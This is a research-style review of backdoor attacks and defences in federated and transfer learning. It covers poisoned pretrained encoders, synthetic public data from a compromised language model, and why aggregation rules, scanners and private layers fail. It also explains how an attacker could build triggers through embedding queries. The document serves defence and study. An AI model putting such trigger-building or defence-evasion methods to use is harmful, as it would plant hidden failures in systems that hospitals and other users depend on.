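*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) distinguishes editing an encoder's weights from placing poisoned images on the internet for an encoder's developers to collect. Only the second is data poisoning. Both can produce the same kind of encoder, but an attacker who only places images has less control over what the encoder learns.

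### What the attacker must know about the later task

In Jia and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't need the later training data, but must choose the task and target class in advance and have at least one image of that class. Suppose the attacker prepared the extractor for "healthy" and the hospitals grade tumours instead. The stamped scan still gets an embedding like a healthy scan's, and the head assigns it to the nearest grade, perhaps the mildest. The trigger still causes errors, but the attacker no longer chooses which grade the scan gets.

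A change of dataset matters less if the new dataset still contains the target class. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, prepared a backdoor with one collection of aerial photographs and had the victim fine-tune on another. Both collections include the target class, "parking lot". With a ResNet-50 network, the trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87% of the images from other classes. They don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

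They also tested tissue slides, with "no tumour" as the target. The victim trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on a fourth, and the trigger changed the answer for 72% of the slides with tumours. The 72% excludes slides the model already misclassified as "no tumour" without the trigger. An older attack, Latent Backdoor, had an ordinary ASR of 57% on these slides but changed the answer for only 2% of those with tumours.

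Jin and colleagues fit their trigger to fine-tuned models, so, as with other optimised triggers, it may partly work as an adversarial example.

The attacker could probably learn a hospital federation's task, because the organisers have to tell prospective members what the model is for.

### Persistence in federated meta-learning

In federated meta-learning, clients train a shared starting model that each can adapt to new classes with a few examples. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) tested whether that adaptation removes a backdoor. The attacker, one of four clients, trained on poisoned data and sent a single update boosted threefold. This is model poisoning from inside the federation, but it left the honest users in the same position as hospitals with a backdoored starting model.

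On handwritten characters from many alphabets, the model assigned about 78% of triggered images to the target class right after the attack, and 50% after 50 honest rounds. On ordinary photographs, the rate for images the attacker hadn't trained on fell only from 55% to 48% in 100 rounds. When honest users fine-tuned ten times longer than usual, the rate in most cases fell by ten percentage points or less.

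Each test task had five classes, always including the target, so guessing would give 20%. If a user's five classes were drawn at random from 64, the target would be among them only 8% of the time.

As a defence, Chen and colleagues had each user mix the shared weights with random ones, in a ratio of three to seven, before fine-tuning. The user then classified an image by comparing its embedding with those of their own labelled examples. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but accuracy on new classes of photographs dropped from roughly 50% to 35%. Comparing embeddings wouldn't be enough against an encoder like Jia and colleagues', because the labelled examples nearest to a stamped scan would be healthy ones, so the random weights and fine-tuning would have to remove the backdoor.

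### Poisoned public data

Some federations use public data throughout training. In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions on a shared public dataset instead of model weights, so their networks can have different architectures. Three related studies by Xi Li, Jiaqi Wang and colleagues examine what happens if the public data comes from a compromised generative model. In each, the server uses GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E to generate 10,000 synthetic examples. The attacker has inserted instructions into the language model that cause about a fifth of the examples from the affected classes to carry a trigger and the target label.

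Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, used this data only to pretrain the starting model. A hundred clients then trained all its layers on clean data by federated averaging. After 50 rounds, the ASR was 94% to 99.8% on text and 74% to 79% on CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted dogs with a tennis ball classified as cats. Li and colleagues argue that a good starting model converges within a few rounds, which leaves little time for the backdoor to fade.

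A follow-up got a different result. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, also had the server distil knowledge between the clients' models on the synthetic data in every round. They poisoned the two uses of the data separately, with ten clients and CIFAR-10:

| Data for the starting model | Data for distillation | ASR over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Stays above 80% |
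| Clean | Poisoned | Reaches 80% after about 40 rounds |
| Poisoned | Clean | Declines to about 10% |

The last row contradicts the earlier 74% to 79%. The decline may be due to more clean training in the follow-up, where every client took part in every round and the server also distilled on clean data. The triggers also differed. Either way, a poisoned starting model can lose its backdoor when all layers are trainable, but poison that remains in the distillation data keeps restoring it.

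Distillation preserves the backdoor through the average prediction. If $z_i(x)$ is client $i$'s vector of class scores for a public example $x$, all $N$ clients train towards

$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i(x)$$

Every client has learned the trigger from the public data, so this average favours the target class for a triggered example. It pulls a client back towards the backdoor if private training has weakened the backdoor more in that client than in the others. In the 2024 version, the server also trains directly on the public labels, some of which are poisoned. Giving those labels a much larger weight lowered the ASR from 85% to 65%, although one would expect training on them to strengthen the backdoor further.

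*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) tested clients with different architectures. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the ASR was 84% to 87%, and clean accuracy was about five points lower than without an attack. With evenly spread data, poisoning only 5% of the affected classes still gave an ASR of about 75%. Results on text were less consistent. For news articles, with five clients and uneven data, the ASR was 20% when the architectures differed and 76% when they were the same.

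These figures measure the effect of poisoned public data, but how easily an attacker could produce that data is less certain. A language model can readily write a prompt that gets an image generator to produce a dog with a tennis ball. It is harder to see how a text prompt would put an exact 3 × 3-pixel white square in a corner, which was the trigger in the study with different architectures. The attacker also needs access to the server's instructions to the language model, or must get the server to use a compromised language model.

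### Why aggregation rules miss it

Krum, norm clipping and similar rules are designed to catch clients whose updates stand out. Here all clients train honestly on clean private data, so there is no malicious update to reject. The attack also doesn't weaken as the federation grows. In the 2024 study, with 100 clients and CIFAR-10 data spread evenly among them, poisoned public data gave an ASR of 96.4%. A malicious client that boosted its updates reached 4.0%, about the same as no attack.

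Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, propose limiting the values inside the network instead. They assume that triggered inputs cause unusually large activations in the hidden layers. If a unit's activation is at most 3 for ordinary images and 12 for triggered ones, a cap of 4 cuts off most of the trigger's effect and changes nothing else. The server looks for caps $Z = \{z_l\}$ that minimise

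$$\sum_{x,\,c} \big[\bar{G}_c(x; Z) - G_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \|z_l\|_2$$

where $G_c$ is the original model's score for class $c$, $\bar{G}_c$ is the score with the caps, and $l$ runs over the capped layers. The first term preserves the model's answers on the synthetic data and the second makes the caps small. The server needs no clean data, but the first term also preserves answers on any poisoned examples, so much depends on $\lambda$.

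The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. The accuracy columns give the loss in percentage points.

| Defence | Even data: ASR | Even data: accuracy lost | Uneven data: ASR | Uneven data: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | – | 90.4% | – |
| Norm clipping | 72.4% | 3.1 | 71.1% | 0.7 |
| Clipping with noise | 80.2% | 15.3 | 69.3% | 18.5 |
| Krum | 93.4% | 1.7 | 83.7% | 44.4 |
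| Pruning inactive neurons | 84.8% | 0.6 | 63.0% | 0.7 |
| Activation caps | 4.7% | 3.1 | 19.2% | 0.2 |

The figures for the older defences match those in the 2024 attack study to the last digit, so they are not independent confirmation. Activation caps were less effective against ordinary attacks by malicious clients, leaving an ASR of 22% to 41%. They might also fail against an encoder that gives a stamped scan an embedding typical of a healthy scan, because the final layer would then have no excess activation to cap, though earlier layers might.

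### Checking where the model came from

Jia and colleagues point out that their attack applies only to encoders from an untrusted source, which could be the original developer or someone who modifies a clean encoder and republishes it. Hallaji and colleagues warn that hosting platforms often have weak rules and carry many variants of the same network, and that nobody can tell a harmful variant from an improved one by looking at the weights.

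The hospitals could detect a modified copy by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with one the developer publishes. The check doesn't help if the developer is malicious or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web data. Choosing a well-known official model also has a drawback, because, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes, an attacker can collect the standard public models and prepare poisoned training samples that work against all of them.

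For synthetic data, the server would need to check both the generative model and its instructions, including any system prompt that someone else wrote.

### Scanning the extractor

Checking only the finished classifier may miss a backdoor in the pretrained encoder. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, failed to detect backdoored classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) stresses the need to scan encoders themselves. DECREE searches an encoder for a trigger and flags the encoder if the trigger it finds is unusually small. The survey adds that scanning many layers takes more computation, that the results depend on the choice of layers, and that a careful attacker can try to hide the signs of a backdoor.

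Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their attack, including Neural Cleanse and DECREE. Six either didn't reliably eliminate it without making the model much less useful, or failed once the victim fine-tuned on clean data. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor but works only on CLIP models. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of safety. It is stronger evidence if the hospitals keep the extractor frozen, because they then use exactly the network they scanned. If they fine-tune it, they should scan it again, since fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor.

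Another option is to repair the encoder before using it. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the 2024 method based on mutual information trains a cleaned encoder with the help of a clean reference encoder. Hospitals that already have a good clean encoder could use that one instead.

Each hospital could also check scans as they arrive. *DeDe* (2024) trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their embeddings and flags those it reconstructs poorly. The decoder can learn from unlabelled public images, so the hospital doesn't need the original training data. However, DeDe was among the six defences that fell short in Jin and colleagues' tests. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a detector that needs neither extra data nor training.

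### Unfreezing some layers

If the hospitals train the extractor, their clean data may erode the backdoor. Latent Backdoor relies on frozen layers, and Jin and colleagues report that its ASR drops from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes all layers. The 2024 distillation study also supports unfreezing, because the backdoor in its starting model faded. But Li and colleagues' text backdoors survived 50 rounds with all layers trainable, and Jin and colleagues designed their own attack to survive full fine-tuning.

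Unfreezing also restores a malicious hospital's ability to teach the extractor its own trigger. Hospitals that trust the extractor's source more than each other should therefore keep it frozen, while those that trust each other more have more reason to train it. Unfreezing only the last few layers might be a compromise, but the results above come from training the whole network, so they don't show how many layers would be enough.

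## Transfer learning: which defences carry over

Hospitals that trust their extractor still have to guard against a malicious member who poisons the head. Arazzi and colleagues found no defence designed for federated transfer learning, so they tested defences borrowed from horizontal and vertical federated learning. They ran these against FB-FTL, their own attack, which makes triggers from features of the target class. A borrowed defence can work only if what it inspects or alters still exists once the extractor is frozen.

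| What the defence works on | Examples | With a frozen extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' updates to shared weights | Trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold | The server still receives updates, but only to the head |
| Hidden layers of the clients' models | CrowdGuard | Only the head's layers can differ between clients |
| Gradients that one party sends another | Gradient noise, gradient pruning | None exist, because each client computes its own |
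| Several parties' embeddings of one sample | VFLIP | None exist, because one extractor processes the whole input |
| Labels used to train the extractor | KDk | The server can change them during pretraining |

Gradient noise and pruning would also serve no purpose here, since they hide labels and every hospital has its own. CrowdGuard does carry over, but it has fewer layers to inspect. All clients have the same frozen layers, so signs of poisoning can only appear in the hidden layers of a model's head. Arazzi and colleagues used four-layer heads, with three hidden layers, for most image datasets and a two-layer head, with one hidden layer, for traffic signs.

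### Aggregation rules against FB-FTL

Arazzi and colleagues tested the FB-FTL attack against trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold and CrowdGuard, with triggers of different sizes. They gave trimmed mean the true number of malicious clients, which a real server wouldn't know. In most cases the defences barely changed the attack success rate (ASR).

The main exception was GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, where four of the five defences lowered the ASR. But it stayed above 50% at the lower Grad-CAM thresholds, which produce larger triggers. Arazzi and colleagues suggest that the 43 kinds of sign look so alike that benign updates lie close together, so a slightly different update stands out.

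Another explanation is that GTSRB is the dataset where poisoning seems to matter most. An aggregation rule can only remove what the malicious client adds to the head, so it can't lower the share of images that the trigger flips even without poisoning. An unchanged ASR on the other datasets could mean that the rules failed to remove the malicious updates, or that removing them made little difference. Listing which updates each rule rejected would help distinguish these cases.

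### Why FoolsGold made the attack stronger

FoolsGold raised the ASR on every dataset, most of all on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Arazzi and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. One is that FoolsGold gives more weight to updates near the average, and FB-FTL's updates are near it because the trigger contains ordinary features of the target class. The other is that FoolsGold penalises clients that resemble each other, so it reduced the weight of the honest clients and left the malicious ones, as "unique outliers", at full weight.

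The second account matches how FoolsGold works, and the paper supports it with a plot showing the malicious clients' weights staying at 1.0 throughout. The first account, which is older and the only one in the 2024 preprint by Arazzi and colleagues, describes the rule backwards.

A malicious client's updates can look ordinary in each round but unusual over many rounds. Suppose each honest client's update to the output layer has a part of length 1 that all clients share, and a random part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two honest updates from the same round have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Suppose the malicious client's update has the same two parts, plus a part of length 0.5 in a direction of its own that stays constant across rounds. Its cosine similarity to an honest update is 0.47, so FLAME, which compares updates within a single round, has very little evidence to tell them apart.

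FoolsGold compares running totals. After 100 rounds the shared parts add up to 100 and the constant push to 50, while the random parts largely cancel and reach only about 10. The similarities are now

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2 + 50^2}} \approx 0.89$$

for two honest clients and for an honest and a malicious one. One minus the highest similarity gives weights of 0.01 and 0.11. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, which leaves each honest client with less than a tenth of the attacker's weight. These lengths are invented, and only the similarities between the real updates could confirm the explanation.

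FB-FTL's main results also used FoolsGold, according to the published paper, so the success rates in those results may come from a server that favoured the attacker.

However, it is unclear which aggregator produced which number. The preprint mostly used plain averaging and made three of the ten clients malicious, while the published version has one malicious client. Yet every clean accuracy and all of A3FL's success rates in the preprint's main table reappear unchanged in the published one, so some figures were probably carried over from the older runs. This would explain the odd result for the white square, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without raising the ASR. The preprint reports the same accuracy with an ASR of 17.6%, which is much easier to explain by label flipping.

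The published test of trigger position has the same problem. It reports a poisoning rate of 30%, but its figures match preprint runs in which 30% of the clients were malicious. This makes the small difference between those results and the main ones weaker evidence that the amount of poison doesn't matter.

### Softening the labels before the extractor is frozen

KDk works on the extractor's training labels, so the server has to apply it during pretraining. Arazzi, Nicolazzo and Nocera (2024), in *KDk*, designed it for vertical learning, to stop passive parties from inferring labels. The name combines knowledge distillation, which trains one network on another's predictions, with k-anonymity, the practice of making each record indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others. It works like this:

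1. A teacher network estimates the probability of each class for every training sample.
2. The server picks the most likely class and the $k-1$ runners-up.
3. It takes a share $\epsilon$ away from the main class and divides it equally among the runners-up.
4. It trains the model on these softened labels instead of the original ones.

Class $c$ therefore gets the label

$$\tilde{y}_c = \begin{cases} 1 - \epsilon & \text{for the main class} \\ \epsilon / (k-1) & \text{for each of the } k-1 \text{ runners-up} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

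For a photograph of the house number 3, the teacher might rank "8" and "5" as the next most likely digits. The original label has a 1 for "3" and zeros elsewhere. With $k = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the softened label has 0.7 for "3" and 0.15 each for "8" and "5". With the original label, the loss keeps falling as the model's score for "3" rises further above its score for "8". With the softened label, the loss is lowest when this gap is $\ln(0.7/0.15) \approx 1.5$, and any wider gap raises the loss.

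(The two papers differ on which class is the main one. In *KDk* it is the teacher's first choice, which may be wrong. In the FB-FTL paper it is the true label.)

With KDk, model completion recovered 43.9% of CIFAR-10 training labels in vertical learning, down from 80.6%, and reading gradient signs recovered 38.5%, down from 100%. Main-task accuracy fell from 81% to 79%, and by at most about four points on any dataset. With $k = 10$ on ten classes, KDk gave almost no protection unless $\epsilon$ was so large that the model barely learned, because every wrong class gets the same share and the true class still stands out.

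The 38.5% figure may make the defence look stronger than it is. It is close to what an attacker would get by guessing among three classes. But at that test's settings, $k = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.45$, a new model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 produces gradient entries of −0.45 for the main class and −0.125 for each runner-up. An attacker who picks the most negative entry, rather than any negative entry, would identify the main class immediately.

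In transfer learning the aim is different, since the clients have the public labels anyway. An extractor trained on softened labels separates the classes less sharply, so a trigger made from its idea of the target class should pick up features of other classes too. The 2024 preprint by Arazzi and colleagues used the strongest settings that kept most of the main-task accuracy:

| Dataset | $k$ | $\epsilon$ | ASR without KDk | ASR with KDk | Accuracy without KDk | Accuracy with KDk |
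|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.45 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 3 | 0.4 | 73.3% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| SVHN | 3 | 0.3 | 72.1% | 32.2% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 0.6 | 86.5% | 82.2% | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Only SVHN shows a large drop. Its photographs often include neighbouring digits, and Arazzi and colleagues think that softened labels train the model to use these too, so that covering the main digit no longer determines its prediction.

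The published version varies $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.6. On SVHN, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the ASR from 61% to 32% and lowered accuracy only from 93.9% to 93%. These accuracy figures are puzzling, because the preprint reports 89.4% at the same setting and the published paper's undefended model reached 89.6%. Either softened labels improved the model by several points or the training differed in some other way. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, higher values of $\epsilon$ also lowered both ASR and accuracy.

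Unlike any aggregation rule, KDk changes the extractor itself, so it can weaken a trigger that works without any poisoning. But the public data comes with its original labels, so the malicious hospital could try to get round KDk by training a second extractor on those labels and using it to build the trigger. Nobody has tested how well such a trigger would work on the softened extractor. KDk also can't help hospitals that download a finished extractor unless they retrain it.

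### Keeping some layers private

A client can also keep part of its model private. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested whether this stops backdoors, using six methods that give each client its own version of the model. They used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST with 200. A single malicious client took part in every tenth round. With three of the four triggers, it poisoned half of its samples and followed the normal training procedure, so it attacked through data poisoning without scaling its model updates.

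Federated learning methods that share the whole model gave little protection against backdoors. One of them, pFedMe, seemed to resist the attack, but its attack success rate (ASR) rose by 15% when clients trained for six local epochs instead of three. Methods that keep some layers private did much better. Under FedRep, where clients share the feature extractor and keep their heads private, the ASR stayed below 20% for a faint "Hello Kitty" pattern blended into the whole image and below 10% for the other triggers. With plain averaging and ResNet-18, the ASR for the blended pattern reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

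Under FedRep, the shared extractor still learned the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the embeddings, most triggered images formed their own cluster, but honest clients had never trained their heads to connect that cluster with the target class.

In FedBN, each client keeps its batch-normalisation layers private. These layers rescale the signals between other layers. On ResNet-18, FedBN kept the success rates of all four triggers below 20% when data was unevenly distributed across clients. It gave no protection when the data was evenly distributed, presumably because the clients' private layers then became nearly identical. Its protection therefore depends on differences between clients, so hospitals with similar patients couldn't count on it.

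Qin and colleagues turned the idea into a defence called Simple-Tuning. After joint training, each client resets its model's head to random weights and retrains the head on its own data with the extractor frozen. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after plain federated averaging.

| Network and trigger | No defence | Head trained further | Head reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
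| ResNet-18, small grid pattern | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, blended pattern | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, small grid pattern | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, blended pattern | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Clean accuracy rose by between 1.6 and 3.0 points. Training the head further has almost no effect while resetting it works, as the earlier calculation for a linear head predicts. If a clean scan has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and the second number responds only to the trigger, clean training never changes the second weight, no matter how long the training, but a reset erases that weight. The 39% to 47% that remains on ResNet-18 suggests that the larger extractor itself moves triggered images towards the target class, so even a clean head would misclassify them.

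This finding applies only partly to hospitals with a frozen extractor, because they train only the head together. If each hospital kept its head private or reset it afterwards, no malicious member could influence it, but the hospitals would lose everything they had learned from each other. They might keep only the last of several layers private, but none of these experiments tested that. FedHealth's final step, in which each user continues training the shared head, resembles the method in the middle column of the table and probably wouldn't remove a backdoor.

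Private heads also don't help against FB-FTL or a backdoored extractor, where even an honestly trained head can misclassify a triggered scan as healthy.

Later attacks have challenged the robustness that Qin and colleagues found. *Lurking in the shadows*, which introduced PFedBA, reports successful attacks on ten personalised methods, two of which share only part of the model. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes BapFL, an attack aimed at methods that keep some layers private. BapFL remained a serious threat even under Multi-Krum, the best of six defences. PFedBA optimises its trigger, whereas Qin and colleagues used only triggers chosen in advance, so the results don't contradict each other. Private layers seem to stop an attacker who merely stamps a trigger on images and relabels them, but not one who designs the attack around those layers. *FL-PLAS* (2025)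 nevertheless proposes sharing only some layers as a defence for federations with a high proportion of malicious clients.

### Hiding the extractor from the clients

FB-FTL needs gradients, so another possible defence is to run the extractor on the server or in protected hardware, where clients can't see inside it. Arazzi and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

Running the extractor on the server would require each hospital to send its scans there, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Protected hardware keeps the scans at the hospital, but if the hospital trains the head outside that hardware, it still needs the extractor's output for each scan. An attacker could use these outputs alone to find the region that matters, by covering one part of a scan at a time and seeing which part changes the prediction most. It could then fill that region by altering one pixel value at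 a time and keeping the changes that bring the embedding closer to a healthy scan's.

That takes many queries. A colour patch of 10 × 10 pixels has 300 values, so estimating one gradient step this way needs 301 embeddings. An honest hospital needs far fewer queries, because a frozen extractor always gives the same embedding for the same scan. With 2,000 scans, it could compute 2,000 embeddings once and store them. If the hardware enforced that limit, an attacker that embedded none of its real scans would get about six gradient steps. The limit would have to allow for new patients' scans and for training methods that use several altered copies of each image. Some search methods also need fewer queries, so this is only a rough guide to the protection.

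Hiding the extractor achieves little if the attacker can get a copy or a close substitute. If the extractor is a well-known public network, the malicious hospital can download it. If the server trained the extractor on public data, the hospital can train a similar network on the same data, and a trigger made with that network may also work on the server's extractor. To prevent both, the server would need to keep the pretraining data private as well as the extractor, but FedHealth-style training gives that data to every client for the alignment term.

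If the pretrained extractor is kept secret from the hospitals, they also can't scan it for backdoors themselves and would have to rely on the server or an outside auditor to do it.
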